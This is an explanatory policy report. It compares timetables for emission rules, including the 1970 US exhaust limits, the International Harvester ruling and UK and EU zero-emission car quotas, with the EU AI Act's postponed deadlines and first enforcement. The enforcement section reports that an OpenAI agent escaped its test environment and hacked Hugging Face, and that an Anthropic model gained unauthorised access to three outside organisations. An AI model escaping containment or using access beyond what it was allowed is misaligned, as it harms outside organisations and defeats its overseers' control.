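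The gap widens in the 2030s, the years that concerned the Constitutional Court. With current measures, emissions would fall by only about 80% by 2040, and their total for 2031 to 2040 would exceed the limit by 584 million tonnes, or 21%. The amended Act does not require the government to correct this before 2030. Under the Act, the government also had to convert that decade's targets into yearly amounts in tonnes in 2024, but the cabinet approved the order only in March 2026, and parliament had yet to vote on it in May. The new complainants are asking the Constitutional Court to decide whether a law with these delays still gives people the early notice that the court demanded in 2021.

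## The 1970 US limits on car exhaust

The British and German climate laws bind governments, which then have to get everyone else to cut emissions. In 1970 the United States put dated limits directly on carmakers and set them lower than existing technology could reach. Regulation specialists call such a limit a technology-forcing standard, because companies must develop better technology to comply.

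Congress set the 1970 limits after a gentler approach had failed. Under laws of 1965 and 1967, the health department could limit exhaust only as far as existing technology allowed, which gave carmakers little reason to improve it. The health secretary testified in 1967 that the technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation pushed it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. This history comes from *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruling at the centre of the episode.

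### The 90% cuts and the certificate for each model

The U.S. Congress wrote the limits into section 202 of the Clean Air Act, in amendments that became law on 31 December 1970. They covered three pollutants from new cars:

- Hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide had to fall by at least 90% from model year 1975, measured against what the 1970 standards allowed.
- Nitrogen oxides had to fall by at least 90% from model year 1976, measured against the average that officials actually found in 1971 cars.

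The baselines differ because federal standards in 1970 already limited hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides. In June 1971 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted the required percentage cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The nitrogen oxide cut worked out to 0.4 grams per mile. The EPA later estimated that a car without controls emitted 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Compared with such a car, Congress was requiring cuts of about 95% and 96%.

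For other vehicle standards, section 202 required the agency to consider cost and to give companies enough time to develop the technology. For the 90% cuts, Congress imposed neither requirement and set the numbers and years itself. Companies could still use any device or engine that passed the test.

Before selling a model, a company had to submit a test vehicle and obtain a certificate of conformity, which lasted at most a year. The limits applied for a car's "useful life", which the Act defined as five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. Emissions usually rise as a car ages, so the certification procedure estimated them from a reading taken once the engine had settled down:

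Emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Selling a car without a certificate carried a penalty of up to $10,000, and each car counted as a separate offence, so a company that sold 100,000 uncertified cars would have risked a billion dollars. The agency could also test cars from the assembly line, revoke a certificate, and make a company repair models that failed to meet the limits in ordinary use. To stop companies from building large stocks of dirty cars just before a deadline, Congress let the agency redefine "model year".

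All this revealed any failure to meet the limits before the cars were on the road, whereas Britain learns whether it has met a carbon budget only after the emissions have occurred.

### The suspension clause

Congress knew that it might be asking for the impossible, so it added what Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". From January 1972 any manufacturer could ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. Requests about nitrogen oxides could begin a year later. The agency had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days, and it could agree only if all four of these conditions held:

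1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. The companies had made all good faith efforts to comply.
3. The applicant had established that the necessary technology was not available in time.
4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information showed that it was available.

When the agency granted a one-year delay, it also had to set interim limits for that year, as strict as available technology could achieve at a reasonable cost. It could not grant a second year, so any longer delay needed a new Act of Congress.

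The timing was sensible because carmakers need about two years to tool up for a new model, and the clause let them request a delay nearly three years before 1975. Congress also set the grounds for delay before any carmaker faced a deadline. The European Union had no such clause for the AI duties it later postponed, so it had to amend the law.

### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

Volvo applied first, on 13 March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, rejected all five applications on 12 May, the deadline for his decision.

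The test results didn't obviously support Ruckelshaus. Carmakers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test vehicles. Only one, a Chrysler, met both limits, and only if the agency ignored some high readings that it blamed on engine faults. No car with a company's complete 1975 system had yet been driven 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus adjusted the data for factors such as lead in petrol and the replacement of worn-out parts, and predicted that Ford, Chrysler and General Motors could all comply. On that basis he found that the companies had not proved the technology unavailable.

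The D.C. Circuit criticized his prediction in detail. For Ford, the agency had used deterioration factors of 0.80 and 0.83, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would end at 0.24 grams with a factor of 0.80 and pass easily, but with a factor of 2.5 it would end at 0.75 grams and fail badly. General Motors had hardly tested the most promising kind of catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The agency therefore took emissions from a General Motors engine and assumed that converters tested mainly on Fords would clean them equally well.

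The Academy concluded in January 1972 that the technology was not available "at this time", but thought the larger companies might succeed if the rules allowed them to replace the catalyst and average emissions across cars, and if suitable petrol was on sale.

#### Who had to prove what

The court divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce evidence that they could not comply, since they held the test data, and they did so with results from real cars. To rebut that evidence, the agency had to explain why its method of prediction was reliable, but it had not even estimated the margin of error.

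The companies lost some of their arguments. General Motors argued that "available" meant available in 1972, but the judges let the agency count improvements engineers could make during the two years of tooling up. They also agreed that the law would be satisfied if carmakers could meet basic demand with fewer models and engines. But they ruled that Congress had meant the 1975 limits for passenger cars, so the agency could not apply them to light trucks.

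Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could resolve a dispute about deterioration factors. He would have sent the case back because the companies had no chance to challenge the agency's method before the decision. That seems the safer ground for a court, although the agency would have learned less from it about what a good prediction needed.

#### The cost of a wrong refusal

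During the hearings, EPA official George Allen had set out the case for refusing a suspension when in doubt. If the agency granted one and the technology then turned out to exist, it would be too late to reimpose the limits, because companies would have planned around the delay. If it refused and nobody could comply, it could relax the limits later.

The court thought he had this backwards, because relaxing the limits late would punish the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed its certification tests in 1974, nobody expected the government to close it down, since one senator estimated that about one in seven American jobs depended on car production. The agency would probably relax the limits to whatever General Motors could manage. By then Ford would have tooled up for expensive equipment that made its cars drive worse, and would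 have to sell them against cheaper rivals that drove better.

The judges also thought that a one-year delay would do little environmental harm, because the standards for 1974 cars were already much stricter than those of a few years before. Refusing the delay might even make the air worse if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. The judges concluded that wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one, and on 10 February 1973 they gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to reconsider.

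The judges' point about the leader and the laggard is the strongest in the opinion, and it applies to any industry with a few large firms at different stages. An AI developer that spent heavily to meet a safety limit would be in Ford's position if a regulator then relaxed the limit to rescue a competitor. The point about environmental harm is weaker in hindsight because it assumed a delay of one year. The judges insisted that the 1976 deadline was absolute and reasoned that a limited "safety valve" would make it easier to defend, but it did not hold.

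### From interim limits to the final dates

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973, again on the last permitted day. His decision, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), describes three options. He could in effect require catalytic converters on all conventional cars in 1975, on none, or on some.

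He chose to start with California, which accounted for about a tenth of new car sales. He worried mainly that if companies fitted an unfamiliar device to every model at once, a shortage of parts or a fault in assembly could stop production across the country. California also had the staff and rules to enforce separate standards, and Ford and General Motors had proposed starting there.

For 1975, cars sold in California could emit up to 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The limits elsewhere were 1.5 and 15 grams, which EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus thought most models could meet without a catalytic converter. The limits outside California were still about half the 1974 limits and 83% below the EPA's figures for an uncontrolled car.

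The carmakers had all told Ruckelshaus that catalysts were not ready to meet the full statutory limits. In 1975 they introduced a "two-way" converter, which treats hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Almost all of them adopted it, so converters spread further than he thought the national limits required, probably because companies still expected to need them for the final limits.

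Congress then delayed the dates for the first time in the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974, which the Congressional Research Service (2020) lists among the amendments to the Clean Air Act. A draft statement in *Auto Emission Standards* (Leppert, 1975) shows that President Gerald Ford asked for further changes to the car limits in 1975 as part of an energy bill. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 set the schedule that lasted.

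The table combines Ruckelshaus's interim limits with the later dates given by Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. All limits are in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Original limit and model year | National interim limit, 1975 | Final limit and model year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 0.41 in 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 3.4 in 1981 | 6 years |
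| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1.0 in 1981 | 5 years, for a weaker limit |

For carbon monoxide, the U.S. Congress set an additional interim limit of 7 grams for 1980 and let the agency waive the step after that. For nitrogen oxides, the 1977 law set a limit of 1.0 gram, two and a half times the original target. In 1990, Congress ordered a 60% cut by 1994. That lowered the limit to 0.4 grams, the level Congress had originally set for 1976, 18 years late.

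The law missed its deadlines for all three pollutants. It did much better at reducing actual emissions, since the fallback limits of 1975 alone required most of the reduction. But it contained no target beyond the first one. Lee and colleagues note that after the 1977 schedule the limits did not tighten again until the late 1980s.

### Whether the law forced the technology

The best-known study of the episode is *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, by the economists Gerard and Lave (2005). A 2008 book, quoted in Hudson's *Regulator credibility*, summarises their account. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment, and this led to the converter of 1975 and then the "three-way" converter of 1981, which also treats nitrogen oxides. Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe that the government would enforce the Act. In Gerard and Lave's view, a limit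 forces companies to develop new technology only if they expect the limit to be enforced.

Gerard and Lave (2007) tested this idea on a second case in *Experiments in technology forcing*. In 1970 a federal safety agency ordered carmakers to fit automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later. The same companies opposed both this rule and the exhaust limits, but the airbag programme stalled and repeatedly changed course. Gerard and Lave attribute much of the difference to how the EPA and the safety agency carried out their rules. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier version of their argument, which says that companies had every reason to lobby the safety agency because it could postpone its own deadlines. The EPA had to rely on Congress for delays, which made its deadlines more believable.

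That explanation does not fit well with Chrysler's behaviour. According to the quoted summary, Chrysler doubted that the limits would be enforced because Congress had left the EPA so few options. Both effects seem plausible. An agency that can't grant long delays is hard to bargain with, but if its only other choice is to shut down a carmaker, the company can bet that politicians will step in. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, had said during the debate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown seemed near. Chrysler's bet largely succeeded in 1974 and 1977, even though Ford and General Motors had developed the converter by then.

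Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation for the airbag comparison. They object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box" and assume that carmakers had suitable versions of both devices ready in time. Carmakers had to develop each device as a system with outside suppliers, so one may have been harder to develop than the other. Lee and colleagues use patents from 1970 to 1998 to compare innovation in the two fields, and report that their previous work found that the exhaust limits stimulated innovation. Patents show that companies were inventing things, but they can't show how much of that work would have happened without the law.

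A comparison of the three pollutants also favours the technical explanation, since the same Act, agency and penalty applied to all of them. By 1972 engineers had a promising device for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and companies put it into mass production within three years. Engineers had nothing comparable for nitrogen oxides, the only pollutant whose limit Congress weakened. The threat of a sales ban apparently worked best when engineers were already close to an answer. Gerard and Lave would probably not object, since Hudson's *Technology-forcing policies* quotes their warning that "it is not possible to force invention".

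Others give more of the credit to California, which had led the country on car emissions since the early 1960s and later introduced sales quotas for zero-emission cars. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) calls the state's early standards a major reason why converters are now universal. California did serve as the trial market for converters, but the federal government set the limit that required them. In the 1973 decision, Ruckelshaus limited carbon monoxide there to 9 grams per mile for 1975, instead of the 17 the state had asked for, so that companies would have to use converters.

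The exhaust limits also depended on fuel rules, because lead in petrol ruins catalytic converters and carmakers don't control what filling stations sell. The 1970 Act let the EPA regulate fuels that damaged emission controls, and in 1974 the agency introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* explains. Without these rules, even cars built to meet the limits would soon have exceeded them.

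The suspension clause may have helped the government find out what the industry could do, though Congress had not planned this. The Justice Department's lawsuit had ended in a 1969 settlement that barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this created an "information vacuum", and that the suspension hearings produced knowledge for regulators, suppliers and the carmakers themselves. The EPA had subpoenaed companies that made catalysts, as well as car manufacturers that had not applied for a suspension.

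The evidence suggests that the law brought the converter into mass production years earlier than carmakers would have on their own. They had made little progress before 1970, and buyers had no reason to pay for a device that protected other people's health. The evidence that the exact dates mattered is much weaker, because companies installed converters in 1975 under limits far looser than the ones Congress had written.

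The short deadline probably also influenced which technology carmakers chose. Congress had hoped that they would study new kinds of engine, and many experts doubted that anyone could make the ordinary piston engine clean enough. But the companies had billions of dollars invested in that engine, and the court recognised that even an extra year might not be long enough to develop a replacement before 1976. Most carmakers worked on a catalytic converter to attach to their existing engines. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, now Mazda, were the exceptions, and planned to sell large numbers of cars in 1975 whose engines met low limits without a converter.

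## Sales quotas for zero-emission cars

A sales quota applies to a company's sales as a whole, unlike the 1970 exhaust limits, which every new car had to meet to go on sale. The quota requires a rising share of each maker's new cars to have no exhaust emissions, and the rest can be petrol or diesel. Most quotas also let a company that falls short buy credits from one that has exceeded its quota.

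### California's schedule since 1990

The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, adopted the first such quota in September 1990. It required the largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state in model year 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice that meant battery cars, which none of those companies was mass-producing.

In March 1996 the board dropped the interim targets and kept the 10% quota for 2003, which left companies facing a jump from no quota to 10% in a single year. A panel of battery experts had advised that batteries good and cheap enough for ordinary drivers would not be ready by 1998. In return for the change, the carmakers agreed to put a limited number of battery cars on the road as a trial.

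Carmakers never had to meet the 10% quota. The board let very clean petrol cars and hybrids earn partial credits towards it. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued, arguing that credits for hybrids amounted to regulating fuel economy, which federal law reserves for the national government. A federal judge blocked the rules in 2002, and the board rewrote them the next year to start in 2005. Later versions gave a car more credits the further it could drive on one charge. The quota for 2025 was nominally 22%, but a long-range battery car could earn up to four credits, so companies could meet it with a much smaller share of their sales.

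The board's 2022 rules came closer to counting cars one for one. They set the quota at 35% of sales for model year 2026, 68% for 2030 and 100% for 2035, and let plug-in hybrids fill up to a fifth of each year's quota.

California can enforce its own vehicle standards only if the federal Environmental Protection Agency waives the law that reserves such standards for the federal government. The agency granted a waiver for the 2022 schedule in December 2024. Congress then voted to cancel the waiver under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both chambers overturn recent agency rules, and President Trump signed the resolution on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress could not use the Act because a waiver is not a "rule". The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had also taken this view. Unless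 the courts restore the waiver, California can't enforce the schedule. The cancellation had little to do with whether carmakers could meet the dates, whereas the 1996 retreat was based on a judgement about batteries.

### How the UK quota works

Britain's quota began in January 2024. *The Vehicle Emissions Trading Schemes Order 2023* (UK government, 2023) created it under powers in the Climate Change Act, after advice from the Climate Change Committee. The quota binds companies directly, unlike the Act's carbon budgets.

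The required share of zero-emission cars is 22% in 2024, 28% in 2025, 33% in 2026, 38% in 2027, 52% in 2028, 66% in 2029 and 80% in 2030, according to the UK government's *Updates to the Vehicle Emissions Trading Schemes (VETS) Order 2023* (2025). Ministers have also promised 100% in 2035, but this is still a policy commitment because the trading schemes end in 2030 and the legislation for later years is yet to come.

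To count toward the quota, a car must emit no carbon dioxide and carry a long battery warranty. Most new models must also travel at least 100 miles on a charge. Without conditions like these, a company could meet its quota with cheap cars that few people would keep using.

The Order expresses the quota in reverse, as a limit on all other cars. A maker needs one allowance for each car it registers that isn't zero-emission, and the government gives it a number of them free:

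Free allowances = all new cars registered × (100% − quota)

A company that beats its quota has allowances left over. It can sell them at any price or bank them for up to three years. The UK government's guidance for manufacturers sets out what a company with too few can do:

- **Buy** allowances from another maker.
- **Borrow** from its own future allocation, up to a yearly cap. The debt grows by 3.5% a year, and the company must repay it by 2030.
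- **Convert** a surplus from a parallel scheme, which requires the average carbon dioxide emissions of its other cars to stay at or below their 2021 level. Each gram per kilometre below that level, on each car, is worth one unit, and 167 units buy one credit towards the quota. This is also subject to a yearly cap.
- **Pay** for each allowance still missing. The price was £15,000 in 2024 and is £12,000 for later years.

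Companies can also earn a few bonus credits, for example by selling wheelchair-accessible electric cars. Makers that register fewer than 2,500 cars a year can get an exemption, but they still receive an allowance for every car, including electric ones. Smart registered 1,779 cars in 2024, all electric, and sold 1,779 allowances.

The accounts take more than a year to settle. Companies trade, borrow and convert in November and December of the following year, and the administrator sends out final reports by the end of the February after that. The 2025 result is therefore due in early 2027.

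### Ford's accounts for 2024

The Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Trading Schemes (VETS) 2024 final compliance information* (2026) gives enough detail to follow one company through the first year. Ford was far below its quota:

1. It registered 104,982 cars, of which 9,185 (8.7%) were zero-emission. The other 95,797 each needed an allowance.
2. Its free allocation was 78% of 104,982, or 81,886 allowances. That left it 13,911 short.
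3. Bonus credits, mostly for wheelchair-accessible cars, reduced the gap by 48.5.
4. It bought 12,833 allowances from other makers, which left about 1,030 to find.
5. Its petrol, diesel and hybrid cars averaged 115.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, about 8.9 grams below its 2021 baseline. Across 95,797 cars that is roughly 854,000 units, enough for about 5,100 credits.

Ford could therefore cover the whole gap and bank about 4,100 of the allowances it had bought. The department doesn't publish how much each company converted, banked or borrowed, so Ford may not have done exactly this.

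Without any of these options, Ford would have owed about £209 million. Allowances sold for less than £5,000 on average, compared with the £15,000 payment. At that price, the ones Ford bought would have cost less than £65 million, though the price it actually paid isn't public. Ford could instead have borrowed its entire shortfall and repaid it later, because the borrowing cap for 2024 was 16.5% of registrations, or about 17,300 allowances for Ford.

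Much of the money in this market went to Tesla, which registered 50,049 cars and needed no allowances. It received about 39,000 free ones under the formula and sold 24,533 of them. The main argument for trading is that the number of electric cars can grow where they are cheapest to make and sell, while companies that are behind pay companies that are ahead, such as Tesla. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit had worried that relaxing a limit for the slowest carmaker would punish the one that had invested most, but under a tradable quota the leader gets paid even when a rival misses its target.

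### What the 22% target required

Zero-emission cars made up 19.8% of new registrations in 2024, below the headline target of 22%. The industry still complied because conversion added the equivalent of 4.7% of registrations and borrowing added another 1.2%. Companies also banked a substantial surplus. The official compliance rate was 24.3%, according to electrive's *UK reviews first year of its strict EV policy* (2026), although the components in the department's final figures add up to slightly more.

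So the share of electric cars that the law actually required was lower than 22%. The campaign group Transport & Environment put the average at 18% once the flexibilities are counted, according to CiTTi Magazine, but the requirement was much lower for some companies. Only 9.6% of Toyota's cars were zero-emission, which left it about 14,200 allowances short. But Toyota sells many hybrids, and its other cars emitted 23% less than their baseline. That surplus was worth more than 16,300 credits even after the conversion cap, so Toyota could have met its quota without buying or borrowing allowances. Suzuki registered 22,405 cars, none of them electric.

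Whether this is a loophole depends on what the quota is for. Crediting hybrids makes sense if the aim is to lower emissions this year, since a hybrid helps when it replaces a petrol car that burns more fuel. Better hybrids contribute much less if the aim is an industry ready to sell only electric cars by 2035. The exchange rates slightly favour the 2035 aim, because a company must give up 167 units to gain one credit towards its electric quota but gets only 135 units for converting a credit back.

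Carmakers and their critics disagreed about the first year. Auto Repair Focus reported that Mike Hawes, who heads the UK carmakers' association, said the record electric sales had come "at huge cost" and depended on discounts that companies could not sustain. The research group New AutoMotive replied in Transport and Energy that the final results contradicted the industry's repeated warnings of a shortfall. Both can be right, because a company can comply by selling cars at a loss. But the low price of allowances supports New AutoMotive, because companies would have bid it up towards £15,000 if they had found the quota nearly impossible to meet.

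### The 2025 relaxations

The UK government began reviewing the rules in December 2024, before their first year was over, and announced the result in April 2025 in *Phasing out sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2030* (2025). Although it congratulated carmakers on beating the 2024 target, it gave them easier terms, citing weaker demand than expected and the pressure on manufacturers.

Ministers kept every yearly quota but changed the flexibilities. Conversion and borrowing, which had been due to end after 2026, now run to 2029. The deadline for repaying borrowed allowances moved from 2027 to 2030, and the payment for a missing allowance fell by a fifth. Companies can now exchange credits between cars and vans. Ministers also restored 2030 as the end date for sales of cars that run on petrol or diesel alone, which the previous government had abandoned, but allowed sales of hybrids until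 2035.

The UK government's *The Vehicle Emissions Trading Schemes (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2025* (2025) gives the exact caps. Subtracting the conversion and borrowing caps from each quota gives the lowest share of zero-emission cars a maker could sell and still comply without buying allowances or using banked ones.

| Year | Quota | Lowest share, original caps | Lowest share, 2025 caps |
|---|---|---|---|
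| 2024 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025 | 28% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 2026 | 33% | 16.5% | 0% |
| 2027 | 38% | 38% | 3.8% |
| 2028 | 52% | 52% | 13% |
| 2029 | 66% | 66% | 26.4% |
| 2030 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Few companies will get close to these minimums. To use the full conversion cap in 2026, a typical maker would have to cut the average emissions of its non-electric cars by about a third from 2021, and the industry managed 7.3% in 2024. But another of the 2025 changes makes conversion easier by letting carmakers use emissions figures for plug-in hybrids that are close to those from the old tests until 2030. The new tests give higher figures because they assume that people drive less on the battery. About a tenth of those who answered the consultation question on this change objected, and some of them wanted the scheme to use real-world emissions. The government replied that it was keeping its original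 policy of stopping emissions from getting worse than in 2021. That is reasonable for comparing a company with its own past, but some of the savings companies convert into electric-car credits may exist mainly in the official figures rather than on the road.

Most respondents wanted more flexibility. Charging companies and environmental groups mostly opposed it because they feared slower electric car sales and less investment in chargers. The flexibility does make investment harder to plan. Before the change, a company deciding in 2025 how many chargers to build for 2028 could rely on 52% of new cars being electric. Now the law guarantees a much smaller share, and the company has to guess how many credits carmakers will use.

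The argument for the relaxations is that they probably saved the schedule. A government under pressure from a large industry could have lowered the quotas, as Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, or dropped the quotas for the early years, as California did. Extra borrowing keeps the 2030 figure in law and charges a company interest for its delay. It also avoids forcing the government to choose between waiving a limit and shutting down a carmaker, the choice that weakened the American exhaust deadlines.

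But the difficulty has moved to 2030. That year, makers lose the options to borrow allowances and to convert credits from the carbon dioxide scheme into car credits, the quota rises by 14 percentage points, and makers must repay everything they have borrowed. A maker with steady sales that borrowed up to the cap every year from 2024 would then owe allowances equal to about 77% of a year's registrations, while its free allocation would be 20%. The administrator can refuse to lend if it doubts that a company will repay, which should prevent the worst cases. If several large makers do reach 2030 with large debts, ministers will face strong pressure to extend the terms again.

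An AI law with tradable limits, for instance on computing power, would need the same kind of calculation. Legislators could publish the lowest result that complies next to each year's headline target, then see how much any later "flexibility" weakens the requirement.

### The European Union's 2035 target

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars instead of setting a sales quota. A 2023 regulation requires that average to fall by 55% from 2030 and by 100% from 2035, both compared with 2021. The 2035 target amounts to a quota of 100%, since only zero-emission cars could meet it.

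The EU made the first change in 2025, when it let carmakers meet that year's limit on average over 2025 to 2027. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 cut from 100% to 90%. Carmakers would have to compensate for the remaining 10% with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU and for synthetic fuels or biofuels. The 100% target remains law unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the change.

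A company could cut its average emissions by 90% even if fewer than 90% of its new cars were electric. If plug-in hybrids had official emissions of half the 2021 average, they could account for up to a fifth of its sales, with electric cars making up the rest. The hybrid share could be higher if the official figures for hybrids were lower.

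## The EU AI Act's timetable and its postponement

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed them took effect only six days earlier. By contrast, when the European Commission proposed weakening the 2035 car target, carmakers still had nine years to meet it.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and kept those for general-purpose AI models on schedule. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses, such as identifying people by their faces, and safety components in products such as medical devices. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots.

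### What applies from which day

Article 113 of the Act sets most of the dates. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original version, and the changes are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table also includes the Act's transitional rules for models and systems already on the market.

| Date | What applies | Kind of date |
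|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain AI practices | Start date |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Start date |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling AI-generated content | Start date |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Start date |
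| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Start date after a grace period |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Start date after a grace period |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one working "regulatory sandbox" in or shared by each member state | Dated result for governments |
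| 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use | Start date |
| 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Start date |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Start date after a grace period |

None of these dates is a target for safety outcomes. The sandbox date comes closest in form, because by then each country must have a working scheme for companies to test AI under a regulator's supervision, but a country can open a sandbox without making any AI system safer.

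The two new bans also come close to requiring a result. A company may not market an AI system that lacks adequate safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden images. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. This standard applies to the system's behavior rather than the company's procedures, but the regulation gives no figure for a sufficient reduction.

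Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* also describes the extra time for older general-purpose models. This extra time probably matters little at the frontier, because developers replace their leading models within months. Few models from before August 2025 will still be among the most capable in August 2027.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm) have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. Article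 2 also applies the duties to foreign companies that place models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The further duties are in Article 55, and RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the wording of the first three. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
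- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Only the duty to mitigate risks comes close to requiring an outcome, and it has no baseline, required level or final date. The Commission expects providers to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But Article 55 doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce any of these risks. Reducing the chance that a model helps an attacker would count as mitigation whether the reduction was 10% or 90%.

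The evaluation duty becomes stricter without a new date or an amendment, because its "state of the art" standard rises as researchers develop better tests.

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It dates from 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Under it, each company defines and justifies the level of risk it will accept, so developers propose the main measure of success themselves.

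*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the law. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

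Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

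A company can be fined for breaching its duties, withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. It could be fined even if its model had harmed nobody. A serious accident is not itself a ground for a fine, but it would give the Commission a reason to look for a breach.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The general-purpose duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials were very cooperative during that year. Shortly before the power to fine took effect, research and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use it with resolve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months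 would probably "set the tone for years".

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor the use of their models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

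OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after security incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts with some independence, had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls these cases the first test of enforcement. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

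It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied in the New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU market.

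The Act's wording partly supports both readings. Article 2 binds companies that place models on the market, which suggests that an unreleased model is outside the law. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development". The Commission's reading is easier to defend when the company already sells other models in the EU, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but a court may have to decide whether those sales are enough to bring an unreleased model under the law.

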